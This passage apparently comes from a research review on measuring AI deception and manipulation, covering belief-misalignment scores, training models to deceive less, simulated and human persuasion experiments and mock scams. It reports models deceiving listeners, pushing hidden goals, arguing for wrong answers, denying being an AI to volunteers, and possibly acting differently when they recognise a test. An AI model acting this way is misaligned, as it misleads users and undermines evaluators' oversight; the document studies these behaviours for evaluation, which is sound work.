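Two strategies never appeared in the 13,000 conversations: denying facts the user had described, and sticking to an error after the user had pointed it out. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages both. However, the second could appear only when a user pointed out an error, and the simulated users may rarely have done so.

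Tan and colleagues built a filter that adds up risk across turns and stops the conversation when the total gets too high. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, it cut the share of conversations containing harmful help from 47% to 3%. Llama Guard, which checked each turn separately, cut it only to 30%. But Tan and colleagues' filter also used risk categories designed for relationship harm, so we can't attribute all of its advantage to tracking risk across turns.

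### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

Counting false statements would miss much of what the man who phoned about a bank card did, since he said almost nothing false. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. They call this belief misalignment and calculate it as follows:

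1. List the facts that matter to the listener, and give each a value of 1 if it is true or 0 if it is false.
2. Have a language model estimate how strongly the listener believes each one before the conversation, from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat the estimate after the conversation.
4. At both points, add up the distances between the beliefs and the truth.
5. Subtract the first total from the second, then divide by the number of turns the persuader took.

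In short:

belief misalignment = (distance after − distance before) ÷ persuader's turns

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a house has a garage, a new roof and a quiet street. It has only the quiet street. The buyer starts undecided, with a belief of 0.5 in each, so the total distance from the truth is 1.5. After four turns from the seller, the buyer's belief is 0.9 for the garage, 0.7 for the roof and still 0.5 for the street. The distance is now 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.1, and the misalignment is (2.1 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 0.15. A negative score would mean that the buyer's beliefs had moved closer to the truth overall.

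The seller can get this score without lying, since a remark about how easy it is to keep a car there might be enough. The measure requires someone to know the truth, which is often impossible with a recorded call but easy in a simulation, because the researchers decide what is true.

This formula can understate deception in two ways. Suppose the seller also convinces the buyer, truthfully, that the street is quiet, which raises that belief to 1. The distance falls to 1.6 and the score to 0.025, even though the buyer is just as wrong about the garage and the roof. The score also falls when the same deception takes longer. If the seller had taken eight turns to mislead the buyer in the original example, the score would have been 0.075 instead of 0.15. Testers could avoid both problems by reporting each fact separately and not dividing by the number of turns.

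Abdulhai and colleagues compared the measure with four others. Twenty people rated how deceptive they found 60 dialogues, drawn equally from four tasks: selling a house viewing, giving nutrition advice, asking for a charity donation and dividing a set of items.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of beliefs away from the truth | 0.788 |
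| Deceptive regret | Movement of beliefs in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of turns a judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of turns with false information | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | Judge's average rating of the turns | 0.584 |

The two measures that track beliefs came closest to human judgement. Sixty dialogues are too few to show which of the two is better, because the margin of error around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The raters judged how deceptive a transcript looked and were not being persuaded themselves, so their agreement with these measures doesn't show that real buyers would have formed the beliefs the model estimated.

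### What multi-turn training changed

Even without instructions to deceive, models deceived the simulated listener in about 26% of turns, according to the judge. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, had mixed effects. With the misalignment score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, tuning lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task.

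Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to deceive less in the house task. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task, receives a score and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. The score came at the end of the conversation and included a penalty for deception, so the model could learn to avoid early remarks that were harmless in themselves but later led the buyer to a false belief.

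The best version scored 0.11 for misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, a reduction of 77.6%. Its reward for achieving the task fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant loss, but a drop of about a quarter might matter to a seller. Training on a filtered set of example dialogues seems to be a better compromise, with misalignment of 0.25 and a task reward of 0.52. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable, and one large Llama model given that instruction still scored 0.75 for misalignment.

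These results come from the same task and measure the researchers used in training. The model may have become more honest in general, or it may have learned what keeps this particular simulated buyer's beliefs accurate. Testing it on other tasks and on people would help show which explanation is right.

### Why a single score says little about a model

A score from one task may not apply to another if the same training can make a model more deceptive about houses and less deceptive about food. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* examined this with six models, 13,590 scenarios and six environments: a bargaining game, a debate, a shared village fund, a sales conversation, a hiring-style committee and an email inbox. Fixed rules determined the scores, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion of what counts as manipulation.

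The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five environments and compared every pair of rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The ten correlations averaged 0.055, and four were negative. For example, the model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in the sales conversation.

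With a correlation of 0.055, a model's score in one environment is close to useless for predicting its score in another. Suppose one model manipulates more than another when bargaining. A bet that it will also manipulate more in a debate would win about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. A developer who reports that a new model is "less manipulative" based on one environment has therefore said very little about any other. Averaging the environments doesn't solve the problem, since a good average can hide a bad result in the environment that resembles fraud.

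With only six models, five unrelated rankings would often produce an average as far from zero as 0.14, so a modest shared tendency could easily go unnoticed. The rankings also come from runs in which the instructions permitted manipulation, and models might be more consistent without that permission.

More importantly, the environments measured different things. The village score measured how much a model held back from the shared fund, which is selfish but not necessarily deceptive. The committee score measured bias in a private rating the model gave before any discussion. The debate score depended on how far the jurors' beliefs moved. The correlation may be low partly because "manipulation" is too broad a label for all of these. Existing tests use the label just as broadly, so this is still a problem for anyone who wants a single score for manipulation.

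Conditions within a task also mattered. In the sales conversation, models gave more misleading answers when the product was defective, so a sales test with only good products would make every model look more honest. In the bargaining game, the penalty for lying had the largest effect.

### Simulated targets and real people

Simulated conversations show what a persuader model writes, but not how real people would respond. CogManip's instructions gave the simulated user a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model targeted the user's weaknesses, so the researchers partly determined how often the user gave way.

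Yue and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the user's resistance, and concluded that stronger manipulation has more effect on the user. Their design undermines this conclusion, because they told the simulated user to weaken under manipulation and had the same judge produce both scores in one reading. Similarly, LH-Deception found that the supervisor trusted a model less the more it deceived, but the supervisor had been told to lower its trust when it noticed deception.

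Simulated targets can be too wary or too trusting. Yuan and colleagues told their simulated victim that the situation might be suspicious, a warning that real victims seldom get. Abdulhai and colleagues gave their listener no reason to expect deception, and their formal model assumes that the listener believes almost anything the persuader states. Neither target has savings to lose, feels panic or can call a relative for advice. Yuan and colleagues also used a single, generic victim, although age and knowledge of finance affect how people respond to fraud.

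Differences between simulated targets and people matter less when researchers compare persuaders than when they estimate how many people would be deceived. They can still distort comparisons. A model that is good at frightening people might lose to a model with tidier arguments if the simulated target cannot be frightened. Researchers can check for this by testing the same persuaders on both people and simulated targets and seeing whether the rankings match.

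### Judges with the same blind spots

In CogManip, GPT-4o played the user and also judged the transcripts. If it misses subtle flattery as the user, it may well miss it as the judge too. The judge's instructions also risked overcounting manipulation, because they treated even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as possible manipulation and discouraged scores of zero. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150, but because points were so easy to get, these averages are weak evidence of how manipulative the models were in absolute terms.

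Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the same conversations. After adjusting for how harshly each person scored, Yue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.459 between the judge's scores and the people's, which they took as support for the judge's reliability. That support is modest, because a correlation of that size means one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. The people also differed widely in how they scored, so some of the disagreement may reflect how hard manipulation is to define.

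The auditor in LH-Deception did better. Its chance-corrected agreement with human labels on 155 exchanges was 0.732. Deciding whether a model invented a figure is probably easier than deciding whether its sympathy was excessive.

Replacing judges with people would be slow. An expert needed three hours to review one 16-round project from LH-Deception, and at that rate the 220 projects in the main experiment would take 660 hours. Fixed rules are fast and consistent, but they only work for things that can be checked mechanically, such as whether a seller's answer matches the product's specification.

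### When models recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it suspects that the conversation is a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, raises a related concern in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its results indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. This finding concerns the oversight of AI agents and does not show how often models recognize that a scam is simulated.

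Simulated scams do contain clues that they aren't real, though. For safety, Yuan and colleagues had their models write labelled placeholders, which no real scam would contain, instead of real account numbers, verification codes and sums of money. A model that recognised the exercise might hold back and seem safer than it is. It might also treat the exercise as fiction and commit fully to the role of scammer, which would make it seem more dangerous than it is.

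Researchers can look for either effect by running the same scenario at different levels of realism. If the model behaves differently, its score on the artificial version is a poor guide to what it would do with a customer. If it behaves the same, the test is more credible, although the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

### The case for simulating anyway

The main argument for simulation is ethical. Researchers could not ethically run 18,648 scams on people to see which ones worked, and Yue and colleagues make the same point about exploiting users' psychological weaknesses. No other method allows thousands of harmful conversations without harming a target. Simulation also gives researchers unusual control, which let Xu and colleagues put all 11 models through the same sequence of unexpected events.

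The lack of a safe alternative is a good reason to use simulations to study persuaders. Simulations can show whether a model agrees to run a scam, what it does after a refusal, and whether it invents facts when honesty would lose it a sale. The lack of a safe alternative is a much weaker reason to rely on simulations to estimate how many people would comply, because it does not make a simulated target more lifelike. For that question, researchers can use simulations to find the few conversations worth testing on volunteers, in a form where the volunteers cannot lose anything.

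Simulations also carry some risk. Thousands of realistic scam dialogues could help someone train a model to commit fraud, so Yuan and colleagues do not plan to release their full dataset. Withholding it protects the public but prevents other researchers from checking the transcripts.

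## Experiments in which people talk with a persuasive model

A simulated target cannot show how many real people a model would persuade, so some researchers pay participants to talk with the model. They usually measure each participant's beliefs, randomly assign participants to a conversation with the model or to a control condition, and then measure their beliefs again.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

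Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India), and the persuader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each study went as follows:

1. Participants gave their position on a question as a number from 0 to 100.
2. About a third of them read a set of cards that made a one-sided case. The rest exchanged typed messages with the model, at least five each way. The model always had a hidden goal, and for about half of these people it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques.
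3. Participants gave their position again.
4. They decided whether to take two actions, one of which would cost or risk some of their bonus.
5. The researchers revealed what they had made up.

In the policy studies, people discussed a national question, such as whether American police should use live facial recognition in public places. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a further $1 bonus on their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. They could then consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional.

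Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. Participants who started on the opposite side from the persuader "flipped" if their rating crossed the midpoint of 50. Those who started neutral or on the persuader's side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the extreme. Someone who supported a policy at 60, for example, had to reach 80, so a move to 79 did not count, although a move from 49 to 51 could count as a flip. The measures therefore show how many people changed but give little information about how far they moved.

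The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, 327 of the people who talked with the model that was told to manipulate flipped and 175 did not, so their odds were 327 ÷ 175, or 1.87. Among card readers, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so their odds were 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares who flipped were 65% and 35%, so people who talked with the model were slightly less than twice as likely to flip, not more than three times as likely, as the odds ratio might suggest.

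The shares are easier to compare across studies. These come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published:

| Outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model with hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
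| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In finance and policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did. Their effects on action were smaller. More people staked their bonus or signed the petition after talking with the model, but the difference in donations could be due to chance, and in health neither action differed significantly. Staking the bonus is also a loose measure of compliance, because people staked it on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured, and could do so even if they had rejected the model's advice.

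Belief and action diverged most clearly in India. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to take the actions offered, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. This comparison combines participants who read cards with those who talked to the model, so it may reflect a greater general willingness to sign or pay rather than greater susceptibility to AI. Either way, a developer could not have reliably predicted Indian users' actions by testing only British and American users.

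### More manipulation, often for the same result

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to look for manipulative techniques in the policy conversations. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuader was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the persuader had only a hidden goal and was told not to deceive.

Despite that gap, the two versions had nearly the same effect on people. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between them. Across all three subjects, three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, all of them in belief. The largest was in health, where 55% of people flipped after talking with the manipulative version and 41% after talking with the other. The researchers did not count techniques in the health conversations because they had checked the judge only on policy. The finding that tripling the manipulation made no significant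 difference to outcomes therefore comes only from the policy studies.

Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which models with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Models with only a hidden objective were almost as effective as models that also used explicit psychological strategies.

A likely explanation is that much of the effect comes from choosing which arguments to present. A model that conceals its aim and mentions only the points that serve it is misleading the listener, but none of the eight listed techniques covers this. If so, a low count of techniques would be poor evidence that a conversation was honest.

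People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No technique was associated with taking action. The researchers did not randomly assign people to hear fear appeals, so these results do not establish that such appeals backfire. The model may have used more of them on people who were already resisting, as some telephone fraudsters seem to do with threats.

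The counts also depend on how well the judge recognises manipulation. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. When experts reviewed a small sample of the difficult cases, their chance-corrected agreement with the judge was only 0.15, and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance. A threefold difference between conditions could remain despite many errors of this kind, but the 8.8% figure may be quite inaccurate.

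Akbulut and colleagues also ran policy conversations in which a second model played the participant. The same judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of the persuader's replies when the persuader had been instructed to manipulate, and in 22.3% when it had not. Both rates are more than double those from conversations with people. The simulated participants behaved differently from real ones, and the researchers could also give the persuader more aggressive instructions because no person would see the replies. A developer relying on these simulations would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people, but would have correctly concluded that the instruction raises the rate about threefold.

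### How much does conversation add to text?

The cards are hard to compare with the chat because they contained six short points written in advance, while the model could raise other points, answer questions and keep going for as long as the participant did. Someone who changed their mind during the chat may have done so because the arguments were better, because there were more of them, or because the model answered their objections, and the design cannot separate these explanations.

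The cards also varied by subject. The policy cards supposedly summarised search results, the finance cards gave analysts' opinions, and the health cards quoted reviews from a focus group. The health cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. This complicates the finding that the model was least effective on health. After talking with the manipulative version, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their beliefs about health and 49% did so about finance. On this measure, the model looks weak on health because it was compared with cards that were themselves persuasive.

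Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared conversation with static text more directly. According to Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Their attitudes moved by an average of about 10 points out of 100 relative to a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a single static message, depending on the model.

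If a conversation with a model moves people's political attitudes by 10 points, a static message from the same model would move them by about 7, so a single-message test would capture around two-thirds of the effect. The share it misses could be larger in a scam, where the persuader has to respond to refusals and get someone to send money, but nobody can work that out from data on political attitudes.

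Even this comparison doesn't show that the back-and-forth caused the conversation's advantage, because the model can also say more in a conversation. Researchers could test this by showing each participant's transcript to a second person who started with the same view. Both would see the same arguments, but only the participant could reply. If the second person's attitude moved just as far, the extra material would explain the advantage.

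The material a model presents seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became more persuasive when they packed more facts and evidence into their answers, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Similarly, the most persuasive arguments in Anthropic's earlier test came from models that were free to make things up.

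Most recorded scams persuade people differently. The man who phoned about a bank card offered hardly any facts, and "Avery" spent his time building a relationship with Mandy. Tailoring is also different in a scam, because a fraudster can use what the target said a minute ago, which may help far more than knowing the target's age and politics.

### Paying persuaders to mislead

A quiz has right and wrong answers, so it can show when persuasion has left people worse informed, whereas changing one's mind about a policy is not necessarily a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

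For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were promoting. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues call this compliance, but the figures include people who would have been wrong anyway. Those who worked alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of deception. It was 15.1 percentage points with Claude, about twice the 7.8 points with humans who were paid to mislead. When Claude argued for the right answer, it raised accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 7.8 for humans.

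Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. At the first question, people followed it about 13 points more often than they followed a human. The gap narrowed by about a point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came almost entirely from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. Liu and colleagues compared compliance before and after a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. If the drop had come only from the kind of person who spots a false argument, it should have appeared with human persuaders too.

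A single-question test would have missed this and overestimated how well the model keeps people deceived. But the quiz was unusually good at exposing a deceiver, because each question was another chance to catch the persuader arguing for something the quiz taker knew was false. A fraudster, by contrast, can keep to one story and avoid anything the target can check.

Style may explain part of Claude's success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express total certainty, such as "completely". Compliance was higher in conversations with more of these words, even after Liu and colleagues controlled for length, but they accounted for only about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 used such words more than Claude did but was less persuasive. It still misled people more often than the human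 persuaders had on comparable questions (34.7% versus 28.2%).

### Advice from a model with a hidden aim

The quiz takers knew that someone was trying to influence them. For PUPPET, a collection of 1,035 conversations, Shen and colleagues instead had people ask GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for everyday advice. Participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and then they and the model each sent five to ten messages.

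Some participants got a model with a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging unnecessary spending on money questions. Others got one with a hidden incentive meant to benefit them, such as pointing out cheaper options, and a third group got a model with no hidden incentive. In each group, the model tailored its advice to some people using a questionnaire about their values and personality. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. One statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

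Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points. The typical participant's rating barely changed, while some changed a lot. The average combines models that were pushing people in opposite directions, so its small size does not show that hidden incentives are weak.

Existing manipulation detectors had failed to identify the conversations that changed people's beliefs, so Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Shen and colleagues write in their summary that the models underestimated how far people would move, but the detailed results are mixed. GPT-4o predicted an average rise of about 2 points, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B predicted around 5 or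 6.

The correlations may also overstate how well the models use the conversations, because the models were given each person's starting rating. A rating that starts near either end of the scale, such as 5 or 95, has little room to move further towards that end. A formula that always predicted a move towards the middle would probably get some of the changes right without using the conversation. Until researchers compare the models with such a formula, it is unclear how much the transcripts contributed. Predictions like these might help a developer choose which conversations to follow up with real people, but they can't replace asking those people what they believe.

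### From typing to speech

All of these conversations were typed. Speech would bring an experiment closer to a scam call in several ways that matter for measurement.

A phone call puts the listener under time pressure. Someone reading a chat message can stop, reread it and compose a reply. On the phone, a silence of a second or two counts as a response, and the caller can fill it with another offer, as the saleswoman did with Mr Gupta. The listener also has to remember what the caller said earlier, so contradictions are harder to notice.

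Some of the phone fraudsters Chen studied interrupted their targets or raised their voices. In most chat programs, a model can do neither, because it sends plain text and only after the user sends a message. A typed experiment could therefore underestimate how persuasive a model that relies on pressure would be in speech.

A typed experiment could also overestimate a persuader that relies on volume. Claude wrote five times as much as its human rivals in the quiz, but on the phone it would have had to speak all those words to someone who could interrupt or hang up. To measure what speech adds, researchers could give one persuader the same goal in typed and spoken conversations and assign people at random to one or the other. They would need to record the timing of every turn, because a plain transcript would lose the pauses and interruptions that distinguish speech from typing.

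King says Google DeepMind plans to extend its research on manipulation to audio, video and images, and to models that can take actions.

### Does laboratory persuasion carry over to life?

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much as some fear. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experiments pay people to talk with a chatbot, so they don't test whether it could get their attention otherwise.

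Cost estimates give his argument some support. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter in a political campaign costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest because these figures include the cost of reaching people, which a better chatbot does little to reduce.

His argument applies better to politics than to fraud, though. Fraudsters don't need most people's attention. The US tax scam made money with about one known victim for every 180 reported contacts. Fraudsters also seldom have to change a settled view. The woman in the bank call had no prior opinion about a payment to an electrical shop, so the caller only had to give her one. A chatbot that gives advice already has its users' attention, because they come to it with questions, as they did in PUPPET.

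Experiments also remove people's usual defences. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, partly to stop them discovering that the campaign groups were invented. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and the use of other AI tools. Outside the laboratory, a doubtful person can look up a company or ring a relative, so both experiments probably overstate how easily a model could mislead someone who does this. How much they overstate it is uncertain, because many of the fraud victims Which? studied had tried to check the story and paid anyway.

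Other features of the experiments may lead them to understate how well models can deceive people. The quiz takers knew in advance that their partner might mislead them, which few fraud victims do. The models also had only minutes with each person, whereas "Avery" had months to work on Mandy. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics and held only one session with each person, and they point out that real manipulation may build up through repeated contact and growing trust.

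The effects can also last after the conversation ends. Liu and colleagues cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations moved people towards the truth, however, and a false belief may not last as long if the person later runs into contrary evidence.

Researchers cannot calculate the net effect of these biases, so the 65% who flipped in the finance studies does not reliably predict how many real investors would. King cautions that behaviour in the study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The experiments are more reliable for comparisons, such as whether a new model misleads more people than the previous one under the same conditions.

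### How Google uses the results

Google DeepMind uses the method for this kind of repeated testing. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the level for harmful manipulation concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. King describes this level as exploratory. The framework lists it under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

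The first results from these experiments appeared with the release of Gemini 3 Pro, in its model card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Akbulut and colleagues published their full study the following March, adding the counts of manipulative techniques. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a 14-page section on harmful manipulation, covering threat models, an assessment against the capability level and testing by outside organisations.

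An odds ratio alone is not enough to establish whether a model has reached such a level, because it depends on how persuasive the cards were, and the participants risked a few dollars at most. Someone still has to judge what an odds ratio of 3.44 in a game with fictional funds implies about how people would decide what to do with their savings.

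## Mock scams on volunteers and the limits set by research ethics

A mock scam imitates fraud on research participants without taking anything from them. It resembles fraud more than a quiz or a policy debate does, because the persuader asks the target to do something and the researchers record whether the target does it. It also requires researchers to deceive participants, and the ethics rules that permit this deception affect what researchers can measure.

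### A week of texting with a hidden AI

Gressel and colleagues, who also tested content filters on romance scams, had volunteers text for a week with two partners, a person and a language model posing as a person. The volunteers had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online and did not know that a model was involved.

The researchers recruited 36 people, mostly through one university. Four took part in a pilot, and 10 of the other 32 dropped out. The remaining 22 came from 12 countries and ranged in age from 18 to over 65. For them, the week went as follows:

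1. The partners made contact on WhatsApp and introduced themselves as part of the study team. Participants had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, in text only.
2. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, which moved from small talk to more personal subjects. The conversations stayed platonic.
3. The model claimed to be ill on the fourth day, which invited sympathy. On the fifth, it mentioned that it was helping a friend improve an app.
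4. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.
5. Participants rated how much they trusted each partner, and then the researchers told them about the AI.

The model persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. With 22 participants, that is about 10 people and 4 people, so both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 65% for the model and from 7% to 39% for the humans.

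Because the same people received both requests, the comparison depends on how many installed only one of the two apps. Gressel and colleagues call the model's compliance rate significantly higher, but they report neither that number nor a test. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's app and nobody installed only the human's. If the partners were equally persuasive, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But if nobody installed both apps, the split was 10 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Any overlap in between gives a probability of at least 7%, so the difference meets the usual 5% threshold only if all four people installed both apps.

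The two partners also recommended different apps, with the humans suggesting a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some participants may have had more use for a productivity app. The model also claimed to have worked on its app, so installing it was a favour to a new friend. Gressel and colleagues could have separated the effect of the app from that of the partner by assigning the apps at random.

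The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. One participant called the model a very good listener. Participants did not rate it significantly higher for reliability. The model was also more available than the human partners, since it could answer within minutes for most of the day and revive a chat that had gone quiet. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. The human partners chatted as part of their regular work after six hours of training. Real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, have months of practice and, in many cases, captors who punish them for failing.

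Some participants briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. The model denied it and gave ordinary explanations that fitted its invented life, and nearly all the doubters concluded that it was human. Their doubts faded once the next few turns made sense, much as those of Garfinkel's students had. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The question was also much easier by then, because participants only had to choose between two partners rather than suspect an AI without being told there was one.

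### Mock calls to older people

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested a much shorter scam on people who did not know they were in an experiment. In late 2021, the researchers contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, aged nearly 86 on average, who belonged to a long-running study of ageing. They posed as the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an agency they had invented. They sent each person a letter, and an email if there was an address on file, and then a live caller tried to reach each person twice. The caller described suspicious activity on a file linked to the person's retirement benefits and asked them to check it.

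Most people (441) neither answered nor called back. Another 97 spoke to the caller but were sceptical and disclosed no information. Yu and colleagues classed the other 106, or 16.4% of the total, as "converted".

This measure of compliance is loose because it includes anyone who talked without expressing scepticism and anyone who confirmed that they had not changed their account. A person who told the caller "no, I haven't moved" had done little harm, although Carter's analysis of scam calls shows how confirming details can lead to disclosing them. More worryingly, about 12% of the 644 shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

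The choice of denominator matters just as much. The 16.4% is a share of everyone the researchers tried to reach. Only 203 people spoke to the caller, and 52% of them converted. The 52% is the better measure of the conversation's effect, though a fraudster with a list of phone numbers would care about the 16.4%.

The obvious way to check a mock scam is to see whether the people who fall for it also fall for real ones. Yu and colleagues asked participants about past fraud. Of those who converted, 6.7% said they had been victims, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics and 8.5% of those who never spoke to the caller. These differences could easily be due to chance. People also forget or hide such losses, and being cheated once may make someone warier on the next call. The figures therefore neither support nor discredit the mock call.

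### A cloned voice from a trusted number

Many frauds depend on the target recognising the caller. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes a mock scam with seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers analysed both people's accounts of the experience. The familiar voice was highly persuasive, and the participants thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency. The only immediate defence they could think of was a code word agreed in advance.

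Seven targets are enough to learn what such a call is like but not how often it would succeed. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the true success rate could be as low as about 65%. To find out how much the familiar voice contributed, researchers would also need to make the same request in a stranger's voice.

### What ethics boards ask for

Researchers normally need informed consent, which means that people agree to take part after learning what the study involves and what risks it carries. A mock scam cannot fully meet this standard, because a target who knows about the scam is no longer deceived. An ethics board may therefore allow deception under certain conditions. The board that approved the texting study accepted four reasons:

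- The risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, where people are often unsure who they are talking to.
- Telling participants about the AI beforehand would have made the results meaningless.
- No method without deception could have answered the question.
- Participants would get an immediate explanation and could have their data deleted.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, gives a similar list in the Horizons interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She adds that the knowledge gained must be worth the loss of consent. Researchers who work in a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would from the head of a school.

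Ethics boards call a study "minimal risk" if it exposes people only to the kind of risk they face in daily life. Afterwards, researchers debrief participants, explaining the study to correct false beliefs and give people a chance to object. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for conspiracy theories, and everyone who had heard such arguments went through a structured correction before leaving.

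Debriefing cannot undo all the effects of deception. One participant in the texting study wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Gressel and colleagues had screened out people in severe distress, searched the messages for warning signs, and had staff read them twice a day. They reported no harm. Participants could also withdraw at any time without penalty, as is standard.

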